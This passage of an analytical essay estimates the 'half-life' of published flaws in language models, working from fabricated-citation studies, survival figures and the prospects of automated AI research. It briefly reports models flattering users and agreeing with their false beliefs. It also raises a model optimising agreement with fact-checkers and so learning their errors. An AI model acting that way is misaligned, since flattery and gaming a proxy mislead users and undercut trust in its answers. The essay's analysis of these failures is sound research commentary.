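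The expired findings are mostly failures of ability, while those that persisted or grew stronger mostly concern preferences and judgement. Separating true from false information involves both. Recognising a false statement when asked is an ability, and models have become good at it for well-known facts. Favouring what is true over what sounds true is more a matter of preference and judgement. Flattery is a related problem, because a model that tailors its praise to please a user may also agree with the user's false beliefs. Hallucination in niche subjects, the most relevant finding in the table, has weakened but not expired.

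Queen and Zou looked most closely at fabricated citations. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely made up a citation. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing that the best current models fabricate no citations or almost none.

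Fake citations did not disappear from the literature as fast as they did from new models. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Some of the writers presumably used older or cheaper models, and journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of the errors. Papers like these are likely to end up in training corpora, so a flaw fixed in the newest models can still leave false text for later models to learn from.

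The citation case also shows that "expired" is a lenient standard. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding would have counted as expired even if one citation in nine were still fake. Current models fabricate far fewer citations than that, but some of the 22 expired findings may describe flaws that developers haven't reliably fixed.

### From survival rates to a half-life

Two figures in press coverage of the study seem to imply quite different speeds for fixing flaws. Both come from the Russian article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026). Its text gives a mean life of about 16 months for the expired findings, while a chart caption gives about 60% as the share of flaws still noticeable two years after publication. The caption is a weak source for such an important number, so the calculation that follows is only a rough guide.

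If flaws disappear at a constant rate, the share that survives for *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = 0.6^(*t*/2).

Setting *S*(*t*) to one half gives

*t* = 2 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.6 ≈ 2.7 years,

which is the half-life. Each year, about 22.5% of the remaining flaws disappear. After five years 28% would be left, and after ten years about 8%.

The half-life is twice as long as the 16-month average because that average includes only flaws that have already disappeared. The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, so a flaw that will last six years can't be in the average yet. If researchers followed every flaw for exactly two and a half years and the half-life really was 2.7 years, they would see 47% of the flaws disappear, after 13 months on average. Queen and Zou found that 44% had disappeared, after 16 months on average, which is roughly what we would expect from a single rate. Using 16 months as the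 expected life of a newly discovered flaw would be far too optimistic, since the mean life at this rate, including the flaws that last longest, is 3.9 years.

Queen and Zou also report that most of the findings had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. That figure is shorter than the half-life because it also counts flaws that shrank but remained. Turner's summary, that most claims "don't hold up a few months after publication", overstates these results.

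Counting from publication understates how long flaws last, because users live with them from the day a model is released. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old, or nearly 16 months, when the study appeared online. Adding that delay to the 16-month average would double it. The delay was probably shorter for many of the 50 famous findings, since preprints appear faster than journal articles. In 2023, the median model in a preprint was 142 days old. With a delay of 142 to 474 days, the half-life measured from a model's release would be between 3.1 and 4 years.

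The choice of findings probably biases the estimate in the other direction as well as making it noisier. A flaw becomes widely cited if it is easy to describe and demonstrate, as with models that miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". The attention gives developers a reason to fix it, and the published prompts let them test the fix. According to Gubailovsky, models no longer reasoned for too long about simple arithmetic a month and a half after publication. At the other extreme, the stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. Absorbing a false claim from a training corpus is harder to demonstrate than miscounting a letter, and it rarely causes as much public embarrassment.

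A half-life of 2.7 years from December 2026 would give an even chance of a fix by about August 2029. This estimate treats the problem as one ordinary flaw, although it consists of at least five, and uses the lenient threshold of a fifth of the original effect. The flaw measured by TruthfulQA may not have met even that threshold. In 2021 the best model failed to answer truthfully on 42% of its questions. The small open model gpt-oss-20b, with documents to read, recently failed on about 15%. That is 36% of the original effect, which Queen and Zou would classify as weakened. Larger models may do better, and the two scores come from different graders. But the flaw is five years old, and at the constant rate 72% of flaws would have disappeared by that age.

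The constant rate is a guess. If 40% of flaws were easy to fix and disappeared within two years, and the other 60% never did, the share left after two years would also be 60%, but there would be no half-life. The real pattern is probably somewhere between these cases, with easy flaws fixed first and the rate falling as harder ones remain. If so, a flaw that has survived several generations of models is likely to last longer than a new one.

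### Whether this problem will be faster or slower than average

Progress may be faster than in the past if AI systems do more and more of AI research. Many of the relevant experiments are small. Krestnikov's latest set took less than two days on one processor, and an automated researcher could test thousands of variations on the corpus, the loss or the source labels. It could also make tedious measurements that human researchers have put off, such as counting how often each version of a disputed claim occurs in an open corpus. Complete pretraining runs, which can take weeks, would speed up less because an automated researcher would not make the processors run much faster.

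Automated research works best when a program can check whether an attempt has succeeded, for example by testing code, checking a formal proof or looking up whether a cited paper exists. A program can't look up whether a new rumour about a politician is true, and it can't safely assume the corpus is correct while judging that same corpus. In the comments on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, one trader objected that people can't tell whether an arbitrary statement is true either. An AI system that optimised its agreement with fact-checkers or with another model might learn their mistakes and score better for it.

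Queen and Zou's results only partly fit this argument. Letter counting, arithmetic and fabricated citations are easy to check, and the findings about all three are now out of date. Invented software packages are just as easy to check, because public registries list the real ones, yet that flaw has only lessened. An automatic check evidently helps only if developers use it and care enough about the result.

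Opinions differ on how much developers care about accuracy. Crovitz expected paying customers to force them to improve it, but Tim Sanders, a vice-president at the software marketplace G2, told Axios in 2025: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." The hallucination rates of late 2026 suggest that both pressures are real, since some developers now release models that decline most of the questions they can't answer, while others release models that guess at more than half of them.

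Part of the problem can be checked automatically. When researchers plant a false claim or write an artificial corpus, they know which statements are false and can score any training method without a fact-checker. AI systems could therefore make rapid progress on recognising planted falsehoods and on learning which invented sources are reliable. It is uncertain whether that progress would carry over to the web, where nobody knows whether every claim is true. If a method that works on planted claims also works on real ones, faster research could bring the date forward by years. But if it learns only what planted text looks like, as one of the probes of Slocum and colleagues may have done, developers will still need people to investigate disputed claims one at a time, and faster experiments will help much less.
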